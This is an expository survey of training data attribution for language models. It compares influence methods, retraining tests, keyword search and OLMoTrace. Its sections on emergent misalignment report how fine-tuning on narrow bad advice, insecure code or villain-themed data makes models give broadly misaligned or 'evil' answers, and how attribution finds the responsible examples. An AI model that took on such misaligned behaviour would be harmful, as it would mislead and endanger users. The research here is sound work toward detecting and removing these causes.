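Adding up scores assumes that an example contributes the same amount whichever other examples are present. Near-duplicates violate this. Suppose that the corpus holds two copies of the encyclopaedia entry and that the model needs only one to learn the fact. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if a copy is in the data and 0 if it isn't. The model then knows the answer if

$$v=z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$$

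equals 1. Removing either copy changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. Their sum predicts that removing both also changes nothing, yet the model would no longer know the answer. An exact derivative doesn't help, because the derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $1-z_2$, which is zero as long as the other copy is there. The opposite error occurs if the model needs two texts together, so that $v=z_1z_2$. Removing either text then costs the whole answer, and the sum predicts a loss twice as large as the model can suffer.

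An LDS test is more likely to detect such errors if each run removes more of the data. If every run trains on a random half of the data, both copies are missing from a quarter of the runs. If every run leaves out a random 1%, both are missing from only one run in 10,000, so a method can get a high LDS even if it is wrong about every pair of duplicates.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the additive assumption reduces predictive accuracy. They fitted predictors directly to retraining results, with and without interactions between groups of training data. After a model was fine-tuned on factual associations, the additive predictor explained 58% of the variance in results for unseen subsets, and a predictor with interactions explained 67%. The gap was much wider when small transformers had to chain three additions,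 such as going from 2 to 6 to 13 to 16. The 24 groups of training data for this task supplied the separate steps, and some steps were supplied more than once. Allowing for interactions cut the squared prediction error by 89%. Additive scores therefore seem least suited to answers that a model has to put together from several texts.

### Four methods on one fine-tuned model

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 50 test passages as queries and retrained the model 400 times. The last column of the table converts each LDS into the chance of correctly predicting which of two random subsets gives the better result, assuming predictions and results are roughly normally distributed.

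| Method | LDS | Chance of ordering two subsets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 94% |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 59% |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 56% |

Methods that take more of the training run into account ranked higher. MAGIC uses every step, SOURCE uses a few segments, and EK-FAC and TrackStar each use a single checkpoint. TrackStar compressed the gradients of each part of the model to 1,024 numbers, whereas EK-FAC used them in full. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

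EK-FAC and TrackStar predicted the effect of removing random data only slightly better than chance. These are the most practical methods to run on large models.

### Optimiser, learning rate and length of training

Methods that follow the training run can still fail if they model it wrongly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated several sources of error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They left one example out of its batch, repeated the rest of the run unchanged and measured the effect on test texts. The correlations below compare predicted and measured effects across 50 such examples. Unlike LDS values, these correlations don't depend on the effects of individual examples adding up.

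The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Many formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Leaving out an example therefore changes both the update and the average that divides it, and the changed average affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that accounts for these effects.

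| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

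Using the correct optimiser improved every result by 74% to 102%. Higher learning rates made both formulas worse, because each step moves the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds. To save memory, Deng and colleagues computed the scores from small random selections of the parameters, which probably reduced accuracy more in the larger model, Llama. Its lower values therefore don't necessarily mean that the outputs of larger models are harder to attribute.

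Errors also build up over the training steps after an example is used. In two small digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly but did worse on earlier batches, even though training lasted only 78 steps. Rounding errors and other differences between supposedly identical runs contributed little.

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error in each score that requires no retraining. In the digit classifiers, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. A similar estimate could show which scores to discard for language models, but they did not test the method on those models.

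The longest GPT-2 run in those experiments had 96 steps, while a Pythia run has 143,000. Pretraining also often uses higher learning rates, so both problems should be worse there.

### Whole runs and short windows

*MathaMAGICal* tested this with MAGIC, which already accounts for the optimiser. The models were trained on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and computer code. The query problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the arithmetic training data.

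The team capped the gradient to stop MAGIC from overflowing on the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, but the LDS was then only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each value was calculated from 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation.

The four 100-step windows of the 152-million-parameter model gave far better results. For each window, the team repeated the training steps 48 times, leaving out a different 1% of the training blocks each time, and measured the effect on eight queries.

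| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Lowest LDS of any query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell as windows got longer. With the smaller model and 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The LDS was also low with small batches, but those windows had more steps, so the experiments can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

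On six of the windows, the team also tried the plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, yet its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so a plausible list of top texts is poor evidence that a method works.

Even MAGIC's accurate rankings held only for the run that produced them. When the team trained on the same blocks but changed the batch size, optimiser or damping, the rankings of individual blocks correlated at no more than 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. Averaging over seeds would make the rankings more consistent, but only slowly. Each small Pythia size has ten runs, and if any two runs correlate at 0.05, the average of ten would correlate at only about 0.34 with the average of ten others.

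Patterns by type of data did carry over. In the first window, worked examples made up 2.8 times their expected share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, single facts 2.1 times, and web text 0.2 times. But worked examples and single facts were almost as over-represented among the most harmful blocks. Some blocks of arithmetic strongly helped the model and others strongly harmed it, and their average score was close to zero, so these shares don't show whether a type of data helps overall.

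The team completely removed one type of arithmetic at a time and trained the model for eight passes over the remaining blocks, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team removed the same number of random blocks. Without single facts, it solved 126. Removing code or verbal descriptions had no clear effect. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

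A block-level ranking like this can explain why one particular model behaves as it does, but it predicts poorly which blocks would matter if someone trained the model again.

### Models pretrained from scratch

Dagli and colleagues report LDS values for whole pretraining runs. They trained their smallest model on 2.7 billion tokens and their largest on 18.2 billion. Each of their 256 subsets held 30% of the data, and they averaged the scores over 500 queries. Besides STRIDE and LoGRA, they tested AirRep, which trains a text encoder to predict the effects of data, and two methods that don't use the language model: TF-IDF, which counts shared words, and GTE, a general model of text similarity.

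| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GTE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| LoGRA | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AirRep | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | too slow |
| STRIDE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

All the scores are low, but they don't fall as the models grow. At the largest size, GTE did slightly better than LoGRA, although it uses no information about the model. LoGRA used strongly compressed gradients of the MLP layers here, and the comparison didn't include EK-FAC, SOURCE or MAGIC, so it doesn't show how well gradient methods could do at best. The scores are averages, and results for individual queries vary widely. For the largest model, the standard deviation of STRIDE's LDS was 0.13, so roughly one query in ten would have a negative score if the values were normally distributed.

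In the tail-patch test, STRIDE's highest-ranked texts did hardly better than random ones. After one training step on its top ten to fifty texts, the change in log-probability per token was within 0.013 of the change after a step on random texts.

The measured effects call for some caution. Dagli and colleagues give few details of how they retrained the models, though they mention a machine with a single H100 processor. Training the largest model from scratch on all 256 subsets would take such a machine about eleven months, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

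### Low scores and their causes

A low LDS can come from the test as well as from the method. Retraining twice on the same subset with different seeds gives different results, and no attribution method can predict that difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much it lowers the score. Let $\lambda$ be the variance caused by seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. If researchers average $R$ retraining runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes

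$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Rank correlations shrink in much the same way. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect.

| Model and data | λ | Highest score, one run per subset | Highest score, five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
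| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The formula can also be used to correct the score. Vary and colleagues retrained at least twice on each subset, estimated the variance between seeds, subtracted its contribution from the variance of the results, and recomputed the correlation. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with a half to a fifth as many retraining runs. They also corrected a bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this second correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

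Noise can't explain the low scores of EK-FAC and TrackStar in the comparison by Quirke and colleagues. If their retraining runs had been as noisy as the GPT-2 runs in the table, a perfect method would have reached a correlation of about 0.85 with one run per subset. MAGIC reached 0.98, so their runs must have had little noise. Additivity can't be the cause either, because MAGIC also makes its predictions by summing individual scores.

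However, the methods partly estimate different things. MAGIC's scores describe one run, whereas EK-FAC and TrackStar use no information about the order of the data, so they can't predict effects that depend on it. Such effects may be large, since block rankings in *MathaMAGICal* hardly carried over between runs. Comparing EK-FAC's scores with retraining results averaged over many seeds would be a fairer test.

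For the models pretrained from scratch, the noise is unknown. Even if it were as high as on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset, Vary and colleagues' correction would raise LoGRA's score for the largest model only from 0.11 to 0.24, and STRIDE's from 0.17 to 0.35. The correction would not change their order, because it multiplies every method's score on a given query by the same factor. Assuming additivity may cause more error here than in the fine-tuning test, since each run leaves out 70% of the data and many facts lose several of their sources at once. But the additive predictor that Heidari and colleagues fitted to factual fine-tuning still correlated at 0.76 or higher with the results. Unless pretraining is very different, much of the shortfall probably comes from errors in the scores themselves.

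A method with a low LDS can still be useful. The prediction for a random subset adds up the scores of thousands or millions of examples, so small errors in the scores of unimportant examples can together outweigh a few large, correct scores. Someone looking for the source of an answer needs only those few. Testing them requires retraining without the top-ranked examples, rather than without a random share of the data.

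### The size at which direct checks stop

In these tests, the largest models with an LDS for pretraining have 1.38 billion parameters and were trained on a sixteenth as much text as a Pythia model. MAGIC's exact scores have passed retraining tests in pretraining only for models of up to 152 million parameters, and only over short windows. Deng and colleagues removed single examples from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, but the training run had only 64 steps. Quirke and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with selected training tokens removed and compared the result with random removal, but an LDS requires more runs than they did. None of these tests covered the original pretraining of a Pythia or OLMo model.

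Comparing methods with each other can't replace testing them against retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings that twelve methods produced on seven fine-tuned language models. The rankings agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, and little when they used different kinds. Any two methods that predicted retraining almost perfectly would have to agree, so at most one kind of method can be highly accurate. Finding out which kind, if any, requires retraining.

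Retraining is a practical way to check influence scores directly on the smallest Pythia models. Training Pythia-70M on 256 subsets, each containing 30% of its data, would take about 290 processor-days, or less than five days on 64 processors. The same test would take about 11 processor-years for Pythia-1B and 130 for Pythia-12B.

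## Fine-tuning data, and what happens when top-ranked examples are removed

Retraining can take minutes if only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples in 369 steps. A Pythia run uses about 25,000 times as many sequences. If an example averages 300 tokens, the fine-tuning run needs about three minutes on the processor assumed in the estimates above. Paulo and colleagues could therefore repeat each removal experiment twelve times with different seeds. With fine-tuning, the researcher also controls the data, its order and the optimiser, can save every checkpoint, and can score every example without a keyword filter.

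The harder problem is that fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from pretraining. If an assistant built on Pythia names Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, it probably learned the fact from the Pile, and fine-tuning may only have trained it to answer questions. A search of the fine-tuning data will still rank some example first, even if the fact came from pretraining.

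### Carrying influence back to pretraining

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derived a formula that connects a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss, $L_{\text{ft}}$, plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

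$$\theta^{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this sum is zero at the minimum. A small shift $\delta$ in the pretrained parameters therefore shifts the fine-tuned ones by $\alpha(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\delta$, where $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The ordinary influence formula gives the shift that a pretraining example $x$ causes in the pretrained parameters. Combining the two, and dropping the constant $\alpha$ because it does not affect rankings, gives

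$$\mathcal I(x,q)=\nabla q(\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Fine-tuning preserves a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ of the pretraining shift in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\sigma$. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, it preserves the whole shift where that loss is flat ($\sigma=0$) but only about 1% of it where $\sigma=0.01$. Bao and colleagues approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC.

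Actual fine-tuning rarely includes this penalty. To defend the assumption, Bao and colleagues measured how far the parameters of two models moved during fine-tuning. The distance was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. One of the models was dolly-v2-3b, an assistant fine-tuned from Pythia-2.8B, for which the penalty would add 0.0047 to a final training loss of 0.82. These measurements show that the parameters stay close to their pretrained values, but not that fine-tuning reached the minimum the formula requires.

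They then tested whether the scores could find sentences that state a fact, using BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. With little damping, the two-stage formula found these sentences more often than BM25 or an influence score computed from the fine-tuned model alone. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the two influence formulas and a plain comparison of gradients gave similar results. All the methods were far from perfect, and they did not check whether removing the sentences would change the answers.

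An example from dolly-v2-3b shows how hard such results are to interpret. Asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar one in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues note that the article is highly relevant, but their search had already narrowed the candidates to texts with a similar meaning. Although the article contradicts the model's answer, it may still have strengthened the link between fortune cookies and China, but only retraining without it could confirm that.

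### Removing top-ranked texts from Pythia's fine-tuning data

In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on 2,000 web texts, removed those with the highest influence on 200 test texts, and fine-tuned again. To save memory, their method keeps only 128 randomly chosen entries of each gradient. They measured the effect of removing the texts by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity was 25.23 with all the data. The table gives averages over five runs.

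| Share of texts removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by LoGRA | Chosen by 128 gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.52 | 25.68 | 25.51 |
| 20% | 25.91 | 25.89 | 26.05 |
| 35% | 26.28 | 26.62 | 26.55 |
| 40% | 26.49 | 26.79 | 26.80 |

Removing the 10% of examples that the new method ranked highest raised perplexity no more than removing a random 10%. At 40%, removing the top-ranked examples raised perplexity by 1.57 and removing random ones raised it by 1.26, so about four fifths of the increase came from having less data. For Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuned on 10,700 texts from six sources, removing the top 40% raised perplexity only from 2.54 to 2.58, an increase too small to show much difference between methods.

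The same scores looked much better in a test without retraining. For 83% of the test texts, the most influential training text came from the same source, such as news articles or Java code, compared with 17% for random choice. Recognising a kind of text is easier than finding the particular examples that matter. The choice of query also matters, because average loss on general text depends a little on almost every example, so there may be no small group whose removal would raise it much.

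### Which bad advice makes a model harmful

Removing top-ranked examples has clearer effects on behaviour that the model rarely showed before fine-tuning. A model trained on harmful advice in one narrow field may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues studied this using wrong advice about careers, cars and education. Jaburi and colleagues submitted what appears to be an earlier version of the work in 2025 and later withdrew it, according to the references in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026).

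For the career experiment, the team trained an adapter on the bad advice, starting from Ai2's instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B. The model then answered 44 questions ten times each, and another language model rated how well each answer agreed with human values. The query used these ratings much as described above for Bergson. This cancels what good and bad answers to a question have in common.

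As a baseline, the team used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is without looking at the model under study.

| Examples removed before retraining | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | no significant change |
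| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The scores therefore contain information that WildGuard's ratings lack. Half of the evaluation questions were enough to compute them, and the cosine similarity of gradients at the last checkpoint did almost as well as EK-FAC. But WildGuard became competitive when the team mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, because a harmfulness rating is more useful when some of the data is harmless.

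Removing the fifth of the examples ranked most influential lowered misalignment by only five percentage points, because the remaining 4,720 examples have much the same effect on the model. Training on small subsets gave larger differences. A model trained on 5% of the examples gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with one selection and 20% with another. When the researchers sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, misalignment tended to rise with influence across the whole range, so the ranking was informative beyond the most extreme examples.

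Influence scores from other models worked less well for choosing Olmo's data. Scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of one model. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. An example's influence thus depends partly on the model.

Paulo and colleagues could not establish what the influential examples have in common. Highly ranked advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Selecting data by these properties also changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Some examples may have a stronger effect on everything the model learns. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice within the original subject, from about 95% to just under 80% of answers.

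Emergent misalignment may also draw on pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) linked it to features inside four open-weight models, and linked those features to web documents about villains and domination in a substitute for the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written instructions and responses based on the same content did, so harmful subject matter alone was not enough. The documents could still have predisposed the models to emergent misalignment during pretraining, but testing this would require changing the pretraining data.

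### A direction inside the model as the query

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the loss on an answer with a direction in the model's internal activations. Let $a(z;\theta)$ be the activations of one layer on a test text $z$, and let $v$ be a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The score is

$$\mathcal I_v(x)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(z;\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$$

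A trait's activation rises as the model moves towards the trait, whereas a loss would fall, so the minus sign keeps scores positive for examples that strengthen the trait.

This can reduce the effect of incidental wording. For example, one harmful answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the new score linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. But the researcher has to choose the direction in advance, and if the behaviour depends on something else, the search will still return examples related to the chosen trait.

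Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or faulty: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the models and had a language model rate the answers for evil or flattery. Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions in every domain. Training on a small, highly ranked part of the data often led to a higher evil score than training on all of it. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on the selected part.

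Scores that need less computation sometimes did as well. The simplest leaves out all gradients and computes $v\cdot a(x)$, which measures how strongly the training text activates the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. The simpler score worked well for opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematical mistakes, which do not look evil even if training on them strengthens that trait.

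This simple scoring method also gave the best result on OASST1, a real collection of conversations for training assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

Ordinary habits seem harder to remove. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes tests of many attribution methods, including EK-FAC, on behaviours such as bold formatting, presenting both sides and political lean. None of the methods beat random removal on most of these behaviours. Removing 10% of documents did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, although fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling"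 or "concern". The methods did work when the researchers mixed data that causes emergent misalignment into harmless data, and a language model acting as judge did best. The success of removal on bad-advice datasets may therefore be weak evidence about behaviour that a model could have learned from many sources.

### Planted facts with a known source

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on made-up functions that always return the same value, and on made-up rules for sorting objects. Because these facts were invented, the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents, not from pretraining. The researchers measured what share of a fact's $N$ source documents appeared among the $N$ highest-ranked ones.

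As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another method that compares compressed gradients. Distractors, which imitated the wording of the question but described an irrelevant function, lowered EK-FAC's results and reduced TRAK's to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the functions and rules had distinctive words.

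Part of this drop need not be an error, because removing one of 50 documents may change almost nothing, as with the duplicate encyclopaedia entries above. But Yu and colleagues also found two avoidable causes. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, although only a few tokens state the fact, so the others can drown them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, then

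$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key token with probability 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient a hundredfold. This is reasonable for predicting the effect of one more training step, but it makes it hard to find where the model learned the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and averaged only the ten highest token scores per document.

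In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, the plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the sources. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, and changing the loss instead raised it to 35%. Doing both found every source.

Changing the loss also helped in a removal test with real facts. Retraining without the largest set of top-ranked documents reduced accuracy by 8% when the ranking used ordinary TRAK scores and by 40% when it used the new loss. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so the best way to combine token scores seems to depend on how widely the evidence is spread within a document.

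BM25's success on planted facts also depends on how the question is worded. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued training nine models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopaedia articles. They added decoys that keep an article's topic and style but delete or change the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven text-matching methods placed a true source in its top ten 56% of the time for plain questions and 12% for indirect ones. A ranker trained on known answer-source pairs reached 77% and 18%. Neither approach estimates influence, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove a document caused the answer.

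### Why removing documents failed in pretraining

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that most increased its probability of writing a set of toxic sentences. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

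Two problems with the scores explain much of this failure. First, a toxic sentence is also an ordinary English sentence, so training on a text can raise the sentence's probability just by helping the model predict common words and punctuation. Removing such texts makes the model less fluent. Second, a long document may contain only a few toxic words, and a single score for the whole document can fail to reflect them. Even perfect scores might not have been enough, because the model can learn toxic language from the examples that remain.

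Coalson and colleagues changed the scores first. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic sentences from its influence on toxic ones. They then looked for documents with many tokens in the top 1% and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. Instead of deleting the selected tokens, $T$, they trained the model to make them less likely:

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

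Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ given the text before it, and $\lambda$ was 1. The next table compares this method with simpler filters on Pythia-160M. Toxicity is the highest rating among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Training data | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.557 | 25.84 |
| Documents with banned words replaced | 0.413 | 25.63 |
| Documents that a toxicity classifier flags replaced | 0.339 | 25.63 |
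| Selected tokens penalised | 0.101 | 26.77 |

Replacing the documents flagged by the classifier cut toxicity by 39% without harming fluency, a larger reduction than removing half the corpus based on influence. The same classifier also rated the results, which gave it an advantage. The token penalty reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it reduced fluency more in larger models. Pythia-1B's perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22.

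Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that removal fails because whole documents are scored when the relevant text is much smaller. That explanation fits the planted-fact results. But the successful method also replaced deletion with a penalty, so comparing it with document removal doesn't show how much of the gain came from better scores. Matlin and colleagues add that a classifier for individual tokens that needs little compute might be as good a choice, once the compute EK-FAC requires is taken into account.

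### Changing a behaviour and explaining it

The penalty can work even if the selected tokens did not cause the model's toxicity. Coalson and colleagues also used it to fine-tune the public Pythia-2.8B and 12B models, and toxicity fell sharply. EleutherAI had trained those models on the Pile, but the penalised tokens came from a separate collection of web text. The selected text was useful for reducing toxicity, but the scores did not show where the models had learned it.

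Removing data and retraining is a more direct test of causes. If misalignment falls after removing the top-ranked examples but not after removing random ones, the top-ranked examples contributed to it as a group. The experiment doesn't show that each one did, or that they mattered for the reason a reader would guess. In the bad-advice experiments, for example, the ranking predicted the effect of retraining on the model better than the most obvious explanations for the ranking did.

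To test an explanation, a researcher has to change the property that is supposed to matter. Suppose removing the thousand top-ranked texts made the model less likely to answer "Ouagadougou". The texts might have stated the fact, or they might only have taught the model that a city's name follows "The capital of". A researcher could keep all thousand texts, replace "Ouagadougou" with another city's name wherever they call it the capital, and train the model again. If the probability of the right answer fell as far as it did after removal, the stated fact would be the better explanation. If the probability hardly changed, the texts must have helped in some other way.

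## Influential text and text that states the answer

Someone who asks where a model's answer came from may want the training texts that caused it, or any text that confirms it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for causes "contributive attribution" and the search for confirmation "corroborative attribution".

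A text corroborates an answer if it contains the same words, paraphrases them or logically implies them. The text doesn't have to come from the training data, and it would corroborate the same answer from any other model. Contributive attribution considers only training texts and compares the model with one trained without the text in question. Influence scores compare the two models' loss, which can change even when the answer doesn't. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the meaning of the two models' answers as well. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A text counts as a cause if the model trained without it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model answers "3,475,000 metres", which is the same length.

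A text can confirm an answer without having caused it. For example, an encyclopaedia entry in the Pile could confirm that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, but it can't have affected a Pythia model whose training ended before reaching that entry.

Conversely, a text can cause an answer without confirming it. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced the attribution method of that name, gives the example of a model that calls a person from Korea "Korean" because it trained on "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian". The sentence taught the model how such words are formed but contains no information about Korea.

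### OLMoTrace: exact matches within seconds

Ai2's public chat site has a tool that links the responses of OLMo models to their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works. The tool uses no gradients and looks only for identical wording. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning. It processes a response in five steps:

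1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A match can't start or stop inside a word, or continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The tool multiplies together how common each token of a match is in the training data and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
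3. Fetch up to ten passages that contain each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the response as the query, and colour them by relevance.

The tool uses a suffix array because scanning trillions of tokens for every possible stretch would take far too long. A suffix array is a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given token, the tool looks up where the response from that token onward would belong in the list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so the tool needs only one lookup per token, and the lookups can run in parallel. Finding the matches and fetching the passages took 4.5 seconds on average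 for responses of about 458 tokens, on a machine without graphics processors.

A match proves that the training data contain those words in that order. This can help readers check facts. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool led to web pages with the same wording, which a reader could open to judge their reliability.

A match between an output and a training passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the output. It also doesn't prove that the statement is true, since the matching words may come from a joke, a denial or an unreliable page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The absence of a match also proves little, because a model can learn a fact from text with different wording.

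### Keyword search against influence methods

BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* that BM25 was better than influence methods at retrieving the source of a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia introductions. They then selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and tested whether each method ranked sentences stating those facts near the top.

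The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked supporting text is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the measure is the average over all queries. BM25 scored 0.78, while the best version of TracIn scored 0.62 and comparing the model's internal activations scored 0.64.

*DATE-LM* (2025) later found a similar gap on Pythia. It used ten supporting texts per question and added 5,000 irrelevant ones. With Pythia-1B, BM25 ranked 78% of the supporting texts in its top fifty, compared with 23% for the best gradient method and 13% for EK-FAC.

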